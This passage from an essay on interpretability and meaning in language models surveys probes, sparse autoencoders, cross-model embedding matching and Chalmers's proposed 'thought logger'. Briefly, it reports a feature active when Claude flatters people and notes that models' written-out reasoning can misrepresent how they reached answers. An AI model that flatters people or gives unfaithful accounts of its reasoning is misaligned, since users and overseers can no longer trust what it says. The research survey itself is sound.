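They tested these directions on sentences from other studies. The impossible events in the first set violated physics, but some in the new set broke other rules, such as a baby about to be born with two wings. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions separated the categories as well as sentence probabilities did or better. Some pairs were designed to mislead a model that relies on associations between words. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense and makes sense with "traveler" instead, but "microscope" is more closely associated with "scientific research". In such pairs, probabilities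 systematically favoured the wrong sentence, while the directions reliably identified the right one. Smaller models gave mixed results.

As models grew larger or trained for longer, they first distinguished inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also find this last distinction difficult.

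Lepori and colleagues next tried to predict how people would disagree. They described each sentence by its position along three of the directions, fitted a simple formula to people's judgements of the other sentences, and used it to predict what share of people would call the event possible. The last column of the table uses the sentence's probability instead of the three positions. The model is Gemma-2-9B.

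| Someone is about to stay awake for | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal states | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The internal states separate all three cases, while sentence probability barely distinguishes them. The prediction is least certain where people are most divided. The same general pattern held across three sets of human judgements. The formula alone can't easily explain this pattern, since the same kind of formula did worse with probabilities or randomly chosen directions.

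An intervention gave less clear results. Lepori and colleagues added the directions to two models' internal states while the models completed sentences. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with words like "spoon". Its completions included "song" and "video game" when it was pushed towards "impossible", and "smile" when it was pushed towards "inconceivable". But Llama-3.2-3B still completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "bat" when pushed towards "inconceivable". The researchers also measured how improbable the new endings were under the unaltered model, and improbability rose in the expected order. However, it would also rise for damaged text, and some of the endings were fragments of web code. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

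### Concepts the analyst didn't choose in advance

In all of these experiments, the analyst decided beforehand what to look for. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, leaves less for the analyst to decide. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a very long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then to recover the original state from that list. Nobody tells it what the entries should stand for. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, using a list of 34 million entries. About a hundred of these are nonzero at any one time, according to Chalmers (2025) in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

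One entry became active at direct and indirect mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and at pictures of it. When the researchers held the entry at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude what its physical form was, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

The analyst still has to interpret the entries to name them. Just under half of them seemed to make sense, and Claude itself did the interpreting, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable. He adds that an entry may correspond to something other than a concept. One entry is active when Claude flatters people, but a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery or even having the concept.

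### Matching one model with another

If several models independently developed the same internal structure, it would be harder to claim that analysts had read it into them. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained in different ways, even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In one test, they compared each picture's nearest neighbours inside a vision model with its caption's nearest neighbours inside a language model. The two lists overlapped more when the language model was better. The highest overlap was about 0.16 out of 1, which would mean one or two shared neighbours in lists of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as a lot.

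Fabian Gröger and colleagues qualified the claim in 2026, arguing that some measures of similarity go up just because the models are bigger. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. Models may also agree for reasons that have little to do with reality, since language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, written by people who share many habits.

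Even so, the structures can be similar enough for a program to match them without help. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one text model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text in both. In the best cases, the cosine of the angle between the translation and the true embedding was 0.92. Yuan and Søgaard did something similar with their Othello models, looking for a matrix *W* that minimises

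$$\lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert,$$

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the internal states of two models. When the program doesn't know which states belong together, it first looks for a *W* that makes the two collections of states hard to tell apart as wholes, then refines it using the pairs that match best.

Triangles show why this can work. A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 fits onto a copy of itself in only one way, so the side lengths alone determine which corner goes where. An equilateral triangle fits in six ways. The embeddings of a natural language are irregular, like the first triangle, because no other word is related to the rest of the vocabulary in exactly the way "coffee" is.

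Yuan and Søgaard report accuracies of up to 99% for what they call unsupervised grounding, and present it as a counterexample to Bender and Koller and to Harnad's symbol grounding problem. But this procedure matches one model's states with another's, and both models learned from lists of moves. Someone who already knows that a certain state in the first model stands for a disc on C5 can use the match to find the corresponding state in the second. If nobody has interpreted either model, the match provides only two copies of an uninterpreted structure, and Putnam's permutations apply to both copies at once.

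Matching a model with a real board would not determine which squares its tokens stand for either. Swapping the letter and number of every square, so that C5 becomes E3 and D6 becomes F4, reflects the board across a diagonal. Because the starting position is symmetrical, this turns every legal game into another legal game. So does reflecting the board across the other diagonal or rotating it by a half-turn. What a model learns from random legal games therefore fits a real board equally well in at least four ways, and its structure can't determine whether a token stands for C5 or E3. The lists of moves also don't show which player's discs are black.

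Matching a language model with a vision model is more promising, because cameras connect a vision model's states to things. If a state in the vision model is already about coconuts, a good match could show that a state in the language model corresponds to it. The connection to coconuts would still come from the camera and the coconuts. Defenders of the learning view can also appeal to Lewis's idea that some relations between things in the world are more natural than others. If he is right, a structure as irregular as language might fit the world in very few ways that respect those relations. But no comparison between models can test whether he is right.

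### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings like these to argue that language models have some understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three kinds of it.

Conceptual understanding uses one representation for many different appearances of a thing. The main example is a single internal state that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge's name, to descriptions of the bridge and to photographs of it.

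State-of-the-world understanding connects such representations into facts and tracks changes. A model with this kind of understanding connects Michael Jordan with being a basketball player, and doesn't just assign a high probability to the sentence that says so. The Othello board is another example, since the model updates its representation of the board after every move.

Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a rule that explains them. The clearest cases come from small models that at first just memorise their training examples and much later, quite suddenly, become able to solve new ones. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found out what one such model had learned. Its task was to add numbers as on a clock face with 113 hours. It had come to treat each number as an angle and to combine the angles using rules such as

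$$\cos(a + b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b.$$

Beckmann and Queloz think the same model can use a rule for one task and a memorised phrase or a crude shortcut for another, as the Othello model seems to do late in a game. So asking whether a model understands in general is less useful than asking what it does in a particular task.

They also consider a sceptical objection. Any system that predicts text well must contain something that correlates with whatever produced the text, so finding a state that correlates with the bridge doesn't show that the state is *about* the bridge. They answer that the state must also cause the model's behaviour towards the bridge and help explain why the model succeeds. The experiment that held the entry at ten times its maximum supports the first condition. On some theories, a concept must also allow for mistakes. To meet this requirement, they rely on Coelho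 Mollo and Millière's argument that training gives internal states functions. Claude's claim to be a bridge is a poor example of such a mistake, because the engineers caused it by overriding a state that would otherwise have been inactive.

### A record of what a model thinks

Chalmers argues that finding concepts isn't enough, because if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even with a complete proposition, the model might take it to be true, be trying to bring it about, or only be supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call these relations propositional attitudes, and the standard examples are belief and desire. Chalmers proposes that researchers build a "thought logger", a system that lists a model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgement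 with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

The idea descends from a problem that David Lewis set in 1974. The task is to work out what a man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person. Engineers have nearly all the computational facts about a model, but they still need a theory for inferring attitudes from those facts. Chalmers finds two main principles in existing theories. Under the first, which probes rely on, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Under the second, which interventions rely on, a state represents whatever it leads the system to deal with. Many philosophers think a complete theory needs both.

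No current method comes close to a thought logger. A probe can find only what its analyst knows to look for, and it needs examples labeled with the right answers, which are much easier to get for Othello than for politics. Sparse autoencoders find concepts more easily than propositions. Models often write out their reasoning, but this can misrepresent how they reached an answer.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues found activity in a middle layer of a language model that was crucial for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they altered that layer to change the completion to "Rome", the model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, though a person who believed the tower was in Rome presumably would have.

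Some philosophers deny that AI systems have beliefs at all, so Chalmers uses a broader notion of attitude that requires no mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This lets researchers study a model's attitudes without first deciding whether it has a mind, but it also means that a thought logger could succeed without settling whether the model has original intentionality. The Twin Earth problem also remains, since a complete description of a model's internal states may not determine whether one of them is about H₂O or XYZ. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the model's surroundings, or settling for a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

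### How the attribution view can read the same results

Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue against the attribution view in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. They say that knowledge of the world doesn't require direct contact with it. People build new knowledge on old knowledge, often without going back to the experiences it started from, and texts contain a great deal of knowledge. They add that if a model were only a stochastic parrot, we would have no reason to expect it to have internal structures that stand for concepts, or to expect that changing one word would affect others related to it in meaning. Meng's experiment partly tests this. The travel advice fits what Gomes and Shyam expect, but the failure to name the tower is closer to what we would expect from a stochastic parrot.

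A defender of the attribution view can accept every measurement in these experiments and still say that "board", "impossible" and "Golden Gate Bridge" are the analyst's words for patterns that help a model predict tokens. The four ways of laying out the Othello board support her, because the analyst chose the ordinary one and nothing in the model determined that choice. She can add that a weather map also has a structure that matches the world and helps people make predictions, but the map doesn't mean anything by its symbols.

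She can't so easily say that the analyst invented the patterns, because analysts predicted how changing the patterns would affect the output, and those predictions could have been wrong. The results also weaken Hattiangadi and Schoubye's contrast between a model that calculates probabilities and Sita, who remembers facts about the subway, because the Othello model calculates the probability of the next move partly by keeping track of the board.

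On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, an intention need only be a thought that is about something and leads a speaker to speak. The Golden Gate Bridge entry can lead Claude to write about the bridge. To hold that Claude has no such intention, they would have to deny that the entry is a thought about the bridge, perhaps because its only function is to predict the words that go with bridges. That was easier to maintain when the evidence came from text alone, but the entry also responds to photographs.
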